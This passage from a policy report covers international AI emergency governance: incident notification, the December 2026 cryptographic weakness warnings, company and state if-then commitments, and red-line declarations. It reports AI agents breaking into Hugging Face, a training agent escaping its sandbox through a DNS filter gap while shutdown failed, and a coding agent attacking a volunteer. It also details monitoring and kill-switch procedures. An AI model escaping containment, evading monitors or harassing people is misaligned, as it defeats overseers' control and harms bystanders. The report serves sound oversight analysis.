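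The discarded cases are more relevant here. The alleged ricin plot, in which AI's role was unconfirmed, failed gate 1. The health regulations handle uncertainty better because they explicitly cover events of unknown cause or source. The WHO heard about the Wuhan outbreak when the illness was still an unnamed "viral pneumonia". Gomez and colleagues do allow for levels of confidence at gate 1, so a low confidence threshold there would fix the problem without a redesign.

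Gate 2 excluded Israel's reported use of AI to pick military targets. The framework proposes no exclusions of its own but follows those in existing laws, most of which leave out military systems. This is understandable, but it removes the incidents that a rival government most needs explained, such as Ruhl's example of a drone that strays from its swarm.

Two cases produced an "alert" result. In one, researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens. The case qualified under the near-miss gate even though little harm had followed. In the other, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work. Nobody identified the operator or the underlying model, so there was no developer to ask whether it had lost control.

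Gomez and colleagues also compared the triggers in existing laws. The AI Act's trigger depends on whether an incident infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights, which a duty officer could not determine on the spot. DORA uses countable thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, and two or more affected member states. An AI agreement could also use countable thresholds, though not necessarily the same numbers.

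Ten incidents are too few to show how often the framework would raise false alarms. The team that built the framework also ran the test, and expects that other assessors would decide some cases differently.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

While these were still proposals, AI models being tested by American companies found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep messages, payments and passwords secret. The same methods are used around the world, so the discovery concerned every government.

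Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the weaknesses, "promptly reported" them to the US government, and consulted it about what to disclose and when, according to their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The statement said the weaknesses had always been present in the mathematics. The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. No harm was imminent, so this was not an AI emergency. The companies named no other government and are withholding their methods and the dates of discovery.

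| Who | What they learned, and how | When |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The companies told the NSA, the signals intelligence agency, and CAISI | Private talks since the summer |
| Britain | The NSA told the National Cyber Security Centre through classified channels | Before 3 December; exact date not public |
| Germany | Its cybersecurity agency urged stronger encryption; whether the NSA had briefed it is unclear | 3 December |
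| China | State media covered the NSA's public warning; there is no public report of a private notice | 3 December |
| Everyone else | The US agencies' public statements | 2 December |

The American dates come from *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, but it is unclear whether all did. Counting from the last day of summer, at least ten weeks passed between the first private talks and the public warning, although the early talks may have been about general progress and not yet about particular weaknesses.

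Britain is the only other country publicly known to have had a private warning. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, who mentioned the classified channel when journalists asked. If they had not asked, Britain's briefing might still be secret, so other allies may well have been briefed too.

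There is no sign that anyone told China. *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (Beijing Daily, 3 December 2026) draws on statements the NSA had put on its website the day before. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed in September was not known to be running, and the agreed text would not have required a warning anyway. Someone could have told China privately, but this is less likely because, VandeHei reports, intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work.

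Britain's briefing let Whitehouse clear up a confusion. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, and many people assumed the two were connected. Whitehouse could say that they were separate, and that the new discovery was valid and affected algorithms now in use. Other governments could only repeat the muddled public information. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on the same day US agencies told everyone there was no "immediate and widespread threat" and told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe security experts struggling to judge the danger while cryptocurrencies plunged. Giving other governments a day's private notice and an agreed explanation would have prevented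 some of this.

Responses to the briefing differed. The NSA wanted faster action on its most sensitive networks, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought their move to the new standards forward to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for its most important systems, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional.

Neither of the main AI proposals would clearly have obliged Washington to notify anyone. Just Security's rule applies once harm has crossed a border, and none had. Under the eight gates, the flaw might have led to an "alert" as a near miss, but a flaw found in testing is only loosely a closely averted incident. The nuclear convention covers events that may affect another state, and similar wording would have covered this case.

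### Why governments hold back

Secrecy was the obvious obstacle in December, but the NSA could easily tell its British partner because the two agencies have shared secrets for decades. Both treaties make some allowance for countries without that trust. Under the nuclear convention, a state can give information in confidence, and the WHO generally keeps what a government tells it confidential until the outbreak has spread or become an international emergency. An international body could receive confidential reports about AI in the same way, but it is hard to imagine the NSA giving it a way to break codes.

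The December case did not show whether a government would report an embarrassing emergency, because nobody was at fault for a weakness in mathematics and the companies could take some credit for finding it. A runaway agent would be more like Chernobyl, because a government would have to admit that a company in its territory had lost control of something dangerous. It might also expect to be penalized for the warning, as South Africa was after reporting the Omicron variant. If Washington warned the world about an American model, other countries might block the company's products, as Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. A pledge not to treat a notification as an admission of fault, which the EU's code already gives to companies, would deal with part of this problem. Governments could also agree in advance to limit restrictions to the affected model and end them on a stated date.

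Uncertainty about the cause is the easiest obstacle to write a rule for. Both treaties let a government report an event before it knows what happened, and an AI agreement can do the same. The remaining difficulty is recognizing that there is something to report. Doctors see outbreaks and report them as part of their job, but an AI incident may look like an ordinary computer failure to everyone who sees it.

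Unlike the other three reasons for not notifying, the fear of helping a rival can be a good one. A description of a reactor accident is of no use to an attacker, but a description of a cryptographic weakness gives an attacker most of what they need to exploit it. Even if a government discloses only that a weakness exists, a rival's mathematicians learn that it is worth searching for.

The United States published the remedy but withheld the discovery. Anyone can follow the NSA's guidance on which encryption to replace without learning how the flaw works, and by 3 December Chinese banks were following it. This suggests that a government could warn a rival by telling it what protective measure to take and how urgently, without revealing the method. The recipient would then have to take the warning on trust, although a good warning is supposed to be one the other side can check. If the companies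 had fully broken a code, American officials could have proved it without revealing how, by solving a test key that Beijing supplied, but the companies had not.

China and the United States have little trust in each other. In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI cybersecurity model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He did not accuse anyone of using them against China, but a private note from Washington saying that American models had found a flaw in everyone's encryption might still have seemed like a threat to his ministry.

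Keeping a discovery secret also gives only limited protection. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) covers a report of 30 November by researchers in Finland and China, who credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses in post-quantum products, 25 of them critical. These are different from the weaknesses the American companies found, and flaws in products may be much easier to find than flaws in the underlying mathematics. But Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. If a rival is likely to make the same discovery within months, secrecy gains only those months, during which the rival's hospitals and banks, which foreign criminals can also attack, go without a warning.

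### What the network of AI institutes can do now

Just Security proposes building its rapid response on the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten members founded in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. A year later the members dropped "safety" from the name, and it is now a network for the measurement, evaluation and science of advanced AI. Its founding statement lists four tasks: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. Members have run joint tests of models, including AI agents, and compared the results.

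The network would help somewhat in an emergency. If a model escaped, a British evaluator would know whom to call in Tokyo or Washington, and institutes that have already tested models together could quickly repeat each other's experiments on a suspect copy. That would help governments agree on the facts, which is the hardest step to speed up. But the network's founding statement includes no duty to notify, no deadline and no overnight staff, and most of its members cannot order a company to do anything. A Just Security article published after the New Delhi summit of February 2026 still treated rapid notification as something for the network to build.

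The network does not seem to have carried the warning in December. CAISI, its American member, was among the first to know about the cryptographic weaknesses, yet Britain learned of them from the NSA. The NSA was probably the right channel for a secret about code-breaking. But a warning about an escaped model would need to reach people who understand models, in countries that have no intelligence alliance with the United States, and the institutes are the natural contacts for them. Binding commitments would require a decision by the members' governments, but the members could share a list of names and phone numbers answered at all hours without one. The nuclear convention has required such a list since 1986. The members could also invite China to add an entry without first settling whether it may join the network.

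## If-then commitments by companies and states

If-then commitments are an attempt to decide how to respond to a warning before it comes, while there is time to argue about it. AI companies have made such commitments since 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI have had to act on theirs. Commitments between governments exist only as proposals.

### The parts of a commitment

In its simplest form, an if-then commitment is a developer's promise to put safeguards Y on any model with capability X, and to delay release or further development until those safeguards are ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

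A usable commitment has five parts. The trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is a capability that makes extra safeguards necessary. A test shows whether a model has that capability or is getting close to it. The required action is what the developer must then do, and the deadline is how soon. A judge decides whether the model has reached the trigger and whether the action was good enough. Karnofsky is specific about the trigger, the test and the action, but he says much less about the deadline and the judge, which matter most when time is short.

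His main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. A company might write out the full commitment like this:

1. **Trigger:** A model could coach a malicious person with a college education, about $50,000, six months and no deep expertise so well that the person had more than a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
2. **Test:** The company tests every frontier model during training and again before release. It treats a model that comes close to the trigger as having reached it.
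3. **Action:** The company offers the model only in ways that reliably defeat determined attempts to get this help, and stores the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. If it cannot do both, it neither releases nor keeps the model.
4. **Deadline:** Training stops within 24 hours of a positive test and resumes only when the safeguards are working.
5. **Judge:** An outside evaluator reads the test results and approves the safeguards.

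The trigger, safety margin, action and dollar figure follow Karnofsky. The 24 hours and the outside evaluator's approval are illustrative. He expected companies to begin by judging themselves, with their boards and hired auditors observing, and thought regulators might be able to write rules based on the results about two years later.

Testing for these capabilities is difficult. Ideally, researchers would ask novices to build a weapon using the model and some basic equipment, and compare them with novices who had no model, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can instead have volunteers practise the difficult steps on a harmless organism, or have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat service and record what the novices need to ask. In 2024 most evaluators used simpler tests, such as exam questions in chemistry and biology. Answering questions is easier than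 helping someone build a weapon, so a model that fails the exam is probably not dangerous in this way, but a model that passes might be. Developers can also miss a capability because they prompted the model badly, or see one that isn't there because the model had memorised similar questions.

Karnofsky's example is about prevention, and he thinks if-then commitments work better for dangers people can prevent than for those they can only respond to. But the trigger can also be something going wrong, such as a model reaching the internet from a sealed test environment, and the action can be to switch the model off. Such a commitment settles the response in advance. OpenAI adopted one in August 2026.

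### What companies have promised

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, to monitor how close its models were to them, and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. The companies were supposed to take advice on the thresholds, including from their home governments "as appropriate", but each would set its own. They had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their safety frameworks.

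Chinese companies have mostly made a milder kind of promise. Seventeen of them, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, the signatories agreed to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix problems in good time. The closest Chinese equivalent to an if-then commitment is a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published in July 2025 as a model for other developers. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer adds protection and oversight. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release. (These red lines are capability thresholds, so they differ from the absolute limits that governments and scientists have proposed under the same name.)

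The early American promises were firmer. Under its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI could not release a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and could not develop a model further if its risk remained above "high". Anthropic promised to pause release and development as needed to keep its safeguards ahead of its models. Google DeepMind kept more discretion. If its safeguards were not ready in time, it would put a model on hold "or implement additional protocols", and it decided case by case which safeguards to apply at each threshold.

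Both of the firmer promises have since become conditional on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if another laboratory released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with a narrower promise to delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic maintained in August that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may be true of its intentions, but other companies can no longer predict from the text when Anthropic would stop.

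Some governments have begun to give the frameworks legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that doesn't follow its framework now risks a fine, but it still writes the framework itself and can change it. New York will require much the same from January 2027. Under the EU's code of practice, developers define tiers of risk, including at least one beyond anything current models can do, and estimate when they might pass the highest tier. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* that covers what Californian and European rules require. Its practices that go beyond the law remain in its older Preparedness Framework.

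### What happened when a trigger came

Companies have reached a trigger, or something that should have been one, at least six times since 2025.

| When | What happened | What the company did | Did a rule already call for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its weapons threshold | Released it with stricter safeguards | Yes |
| By 20 July 2026 | An OpenAI model built for long tasks misbehaved in internal use | Paused staff access | No |
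| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Paused research runs that could execute code or use online tools | No |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out a "Critical" cyber rating for Astra | Slowed the model's development | Yes |
| August 2026 | OpenAI reacted to both the break-in and the possible rating | Paused some training for two weeks | In part |
| 20 September 2026 | An OpenAI research model reached the internet | Stopped the run, then paused most work on its strongest models | For stopping the run, yes; for the wider pause, no |

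Anthropic's case was the most straightforward. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft, without having established that the model needed them. Its policy required this because Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a weapon. The safeguards were ready, so no pause was necessary, which is one of the benefits Karnofsky had expected. Anthropic had said earlier that its commitment forced its security and safety teams to hire much faster. But about a week before the launch, Anthropic amended the policy so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Other people should not rely on the details of a commitment that a company can change shortly before it applies.

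OpenAI treated Astra in much the same way. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model rated "High", and during development for one rated "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required, and that it told the White House voluntarily.

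By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm its "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra, the first it had given at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), "Critical" means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. On 3 September OpenAI released the model widely, with stronger protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026). The release came 27 days after the first warning, but it did not break OpenAI's own rule, which asks for adequate safeguards rather than a long stop. The company's leaders decide whether the safeguards are adequate after hearing from an internal advisory group, whose recommendations they can reject.

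The other actions that summer had less to do with the framework. OpenAI acknowledges in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its existing tests had not captured the new failures in the long-running model. It wrote new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access. In the two-week pause in August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach beyond its current framework. Axios reported that the company was already rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical.

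### From thirty minutes to thirty-five seconds

The August pause also produced a new rule that is closer to an emergency commitment than anything in the earlier frameworks. Small detectors now monitor the internal activity of OpenAI's models as they generate each token, a short piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These look for unauthorised access, stolen data and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same procedure. OpenAI estimates that monitoring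 takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use.

OpenAI's rule sets out a trigger, a test, an action, a deadline and a judge. It also settles in advance that if people are unsure, the run stops while they look for more information, whereas in most crises they would wait for that information before acting.

The rule failed a month later. On 20 September an AI agent training on search tasks was supposed to see only an offline copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that it found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that turns web names into addresses, and reached a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.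 TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown.

| | August rule | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to the alert | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| From the alert to the stop | 30 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Total | 1 hour | 2 hours 45 minutes |

The comparison slightly favors the rule, because the first 30 minutes start when the monitoring system detects the activity, which may be some time after the breach. The alert still took half the time allowed, but the stop took five times as long as allowed. A written deadline is of little use if the off switch does not work and nobody can quickly stop the run by hand.

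OpenAI then went further than any rule required. It paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using work on its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system again. Its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, had rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would notice if it did. Only the second assumption had held. Kahn (2026) observes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the August improvements had not been enough. The pause lasted until 1 October. Three days before it ended, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was writing this proposal during the pause, so it could not have been following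 it when it stopped work.

OpenAI now trains its models offline, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November. If monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that OpenAI can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The order probably goes through Control Room, OpenAI's system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which it announced on its *Safety* page nine days earlier.

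A 35-second halt is much faster than one that takes two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system gives the order. If staff have to decide, an alert may take 30 minutes to reach them and the decision another 30, so the halt adds only about 1% to the total time. The system also works only on OpenAI's own machines, so it could not stop a copy of a model running on rented servers abroad.

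### Crisis agreements drafted in advance

Governments could make if-then commitments to each other. The most modest proposal is to write the agreement now and sign it later. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), argues that binding agreement on much of AI is close to impossible at present. The United States sees no reason to constrain its industry through a treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights. A crisis could change both positions quickly, and governments would then need a text to sign.

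Chatham House recommends that states settle the scope, main obligations, technical and political wording, and means of implementation before a crisis. They would agree on enforcement only in general terms, leaving the difficult questions of enforcement, who bears the costs and how much control a state must give up over its own territory until governments approve the text and bring it into force. The draft would be divided into modules so that states could use different parts for a crisis over a biological weapon and one over a runaway AI agent. Existing institutions would do the monitoring.

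| Step in reaching an agreement | With a ready draft |
|---|---|
| Define the terms and the scope | Done |
| Write the main obligations | Done |
| Decide how states will carry them out | Done |
| Agree that the current crisis is one the draft covers | Still to do |
| Decide who checks compliance and what inspectors may see | Mostly still to do |
| Decide who pays | Still to do |
| Sign, ratify and bring into force | Still to do |

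The remaining steps can take years. Chatham House cites as a precedent the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. The United States had led the drafting of a text years before enough countries were ready to agree on one. The amendment did not come into force until 2019, and the United States ratified it only in 2022. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents moved much faster, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published non-binding guidelines on the subject the year before Chernobyl, and partly because only three states were needed for it to take effect. It still took effect six months after the explosion. A ready draft would therefore help more in preparing for a second AI emergency than in responding to the first, and Wilkinson and colleagues are mainly concerned with the rules that follow a crisis.

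A faster proposal is for each country to pass domestic emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. Officials could then quickly demand data from companies, temporarily restrict an AI system and open international channels, subject to the courts and transparency rules. Because no other country has to consent, this avoids the steps that would remain even with a draft agreement ready. It would also let officials act on warnings from abroad.

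In September 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Venice urging governments to conclude emergency preparedness agreements. According to Zhang and colleagues, the signatories included the Chinese experts Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan. Under the agreements, national AI safety authorities would commit to registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires and drawing up contingency plans, and an international body would bring the authorities together. States would join before any emergency, so they would not have to sign or ratify anything during one. But governments would have to settle now, without the pressure of a crisis, most of the questions that the Chatham House approach postpones.

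*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a post on an online forum, suggests that states would find it easier to sign a treaty now if its main duties applied only once somebody found dangerous capabilities in a frontier system. A government that thinks such capabilities are far off gives up little by signing. The post argues that the signatories would then have an interest in verifying each other's compliance. That is true, but the interest alone wouldn't give them access to a rival's laboratories. Somebody would also have to declare that the condition had been met, and a government whose own company had built the system would be reluctant to agree.

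A narrower commitment could avoid most of this. For example, the United States and China could each promise that if the other sends it the addresses of servers running a stolen model, its engineers will check the machines within 12 hours and disconnect them within 24 if the claim is correct. Each country would carry out inspections on its own territory, and neither would have to show the other a laboratory or a set of weights. Neither government could force the other to comply, but both would have a reason to, since criminals running a frontier model in Shanghai or Virginia also endanger people nearby. Negotiators would still have to agree on how much proof the sender must supply, which would probably take most of their time.

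### Vague triggers, self-judgement and rivals

The case for if-then commitments assumes that people will recognise the trigger when it arrives. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another forum post, considers a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since done so and that companies should act as if they had signed. The example can also be read as a criticism of the trigger, because whether something "looks like deception" depends heavily on the observer's judgement. Karnofsky warned that many early tests and safeguards could seem ill-conceived within a year or two. His follow-up paper for the Carnegie Endowment, in December 2024, sketched more specific candidate triggers.

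Anthropic and OpenAI partly solved this in 2025 and 2026 by committing to act when they could no longer rule out the capability. This shifts the argument from whether a model is dangerous to whether its developer can show that it isn't. Karnofsky concedes that nobody can ever completely rule out a dangerous capability, so the rule, taken literally, would soon apply to every model. A company therefore still needs to say how much doubt is too much. The problem is much smaller when the trigger is an event. When the model reached the internet in September, monitoring flagged it in 15 minutes, and nobody had to interpret whether it had happened. Emergency commitments between governments should use triggers of that kind wherever they can.

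A harder complaint to answer is that the company making the promise also decides whether it has kept it. OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical", ran the tests, gave Astra the rating and decided that its own safeguards were good enough for release. It was at times fairly honest, publishing both the rating and the failed shutdown although they were embarrassing. But the judgement that most affected its income, whether Astra could go on sale, matched its financial interest. Karnofsky replies that self-judgement is a stage, and that long-run success depends on qualified outside auditors and regulation. OpenAI now supports something similar. Its October paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release and for support for independent assessment.

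An outside judge takes time, though, and in an emergency the delay could do more harm than a biased judge would. Different people can therefore decide when to stop a model and when to restart it. The company's own staff should be able to stop it at once, under a rule like OpenAI's that they stop when in doubt. Their bias does less harm in this decision because they have only 30 minutes to talk themselves out of stopping. An outsider with no stake in the answer should decide when the model may start again, since that decision can wait a few days.

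The last objection is that rivals will not stop, so a careful company only falls behind. The history of these commitments supports this objection. In 2024, Karnofsky proposed that companies include an escape clause, allowing them to drop a commitment if someone who ignored it was close to building a more capable model. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted a version of this clause. When OpenAI paused in August 2026, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. Axios noted that neither company was stopping, though both had signed Pacing the Frontier, a joint letter with other laboratories.

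OpenAI paused twice in about two months and released its strongest model between the pauses, so competition evidently does not rule out a stop of a week or two. Nobody has tried a six-month pause. For longer delays, OpenAI proposed in late November that all frontier developers adopt the same thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going on. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to tell when a model has reached a threshold. It did not specify where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

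Rivalry matters much less in an emergency. A company that shuts down an escaped agent loses some hours of work, and its competitors gain almost nothing. The same is true of a government that disconnects a stolen model at another government's request. An escape clause therefore makes some sense in a promise not to build the next model, where stopping could make a company lose its competitive position, but not in a promise to switch off a model that has already got out.

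## Red-line declarations

A red line usually doesn't specify what the parties will do if somebody crosses it, whereas an if-then commitment does. Scientists and public figures have been drafting red lines for AI since 2024, and one campaign asked governments to agree on a set by the end of 2026. Governments had not done so by early December of that year. The EU has its own binding list of prohibited practices, but few of them could cause an AI emergency.

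### Uses and behaviours

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that The Future Society runs with the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), divides its examples of red lines into limits on how people use AI and limits on how AI systems behave. The limits on use would prohibit letting an AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, which the United States and China have already ruled out, as well as social scoring and the generation of sexual images of children. The limits on behaviour would prohibit systems that copy themselves without permission and systems that nobody can switch off.

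People can obey a limit on how they use AI. In early 2026, for instance, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War and insisted on keeping its limits on domestic mass surveillance and on weapons that act without human control, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines. A limit on how a model behaves has to work through its developer, who may not know what the model can do until it does it. Most AI emergency scenarios, such as a model escaping onto rented servers, involve the model's behaviour.

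### Five lines from Beijing

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) brought scientists together in Beijing in March 2024, six months before the Venice meeting that called for emergency agreements. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines and describes the list as incomplete.

| Line | What no AI system should do | Crossed by |
|---|---|---|
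| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself, or build systems as capable as itself, without explicit human approval and assistance | Being able to |
| Power seeking | Unduly increase its own power and influence | Acting |
| Weapons | Substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Helping |
| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Being able to |
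| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | Being able to |

The last column matters in an emergency because a model crosses three of the five lines as soon as it gains an ability, even if it never uses it. Read literally, the cyberattack line probably covers GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" for its hacking ability and then released. The Global Call's version would ban only the "uncontrolled release" of such systems, so a company could still release one with safeguards.

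Outsiders could observe power-seeking actions, but they would disagree about how much influence is "undue". Enforcing the other four red lines depends on the one against deception, because a model that can fool its evaluators could pass the tests for everything else.

Because the scientists did not expect a list to work by itself, they wanted governments to register models and training runs above set thresholds. Officials would then know which powerful systems were in their territory and could stop them from spreading. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and the tests for each line would exist before any model came near it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice meeting, calls for developers to make that case to their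 own governments and for an international body to help verify it later.

In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to set red lines on AI risk, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The companies at the summit later wrote their own thresholds, but the governments have not produced a shared one.

### The Global Call and its deadline

The Global Call began in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, with more than 200 signatories. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* counted ten Nobel Prize winners and two former heads of state among the signatories, and predicted "an uphill battle". The list has since grown to more than 300 people and 90 organisations. Signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub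 Pachocki and Anthropic's security chief Jason Clinton. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and the company Z.ai signed from China.

The campaign's signatories asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign does not endorse any particular line, and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. That probably made the call easier to sign, but it left governments to choose the lines, define them and build the enforcement in only 15 months. The organisers' own plan was more modest than this demand, and ended with the opening of negotiations.

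| Step the organisers suggested | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| States endorse first red lines at the AI summit in India | February 2026 | The summit's declaration was voluntary and set none |
| The UN's scientific panel on AI publishes a brief on verifiable lines | Before July 2026 | The panel presented a general report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts |
| The UN dialogue on AI governance sets out agreed lines in an outcome document | July 2026 | The co-chairs published a summary of the discussions |
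| A UN resolution invites treaty negotiations, or a group of ministers starts them | End of 2026 | No public sign of either by early December |

The UN dialogue was the best opportunity for a red-line declaration. Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of his four priorities, according to IISD, a sustainable development think tank. The delegates had other concerns, and the recurring themes listed in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* included the gap between countries with and without AI, human rights, and children. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) doesn't mention red lines in its account of the closing.

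*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, finds that the governments' statements offered very little about where states could work to keep AI from threatening peace or security. The theme most likely to produce commitments was access to the technology, a reasonable priority for countries that do not build frontier models. The dialogue meets next in New York in May 2027.

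Two groups of governments went further in the autumn, though neither adopted a red line. On 21 September, leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, signed a statement that Finland's president published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is the closest governments have come to attaching an emergency procedure to a red line, but the text does not identify the capabilities or the thresholds, and the only response it describes is a meeting. The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

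On 9 November, Britain, France, Japan and six other governments signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The declaration commits developers to having a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. It also supports sharing warnings about "AI control incidents" and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

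The Paris signatories therefore promised an off switch without agreeing on when to use it. Stanciuc (2026), whose list of signatories differs slightly, points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and reports CeSIA's complaint that it lacks teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussion.

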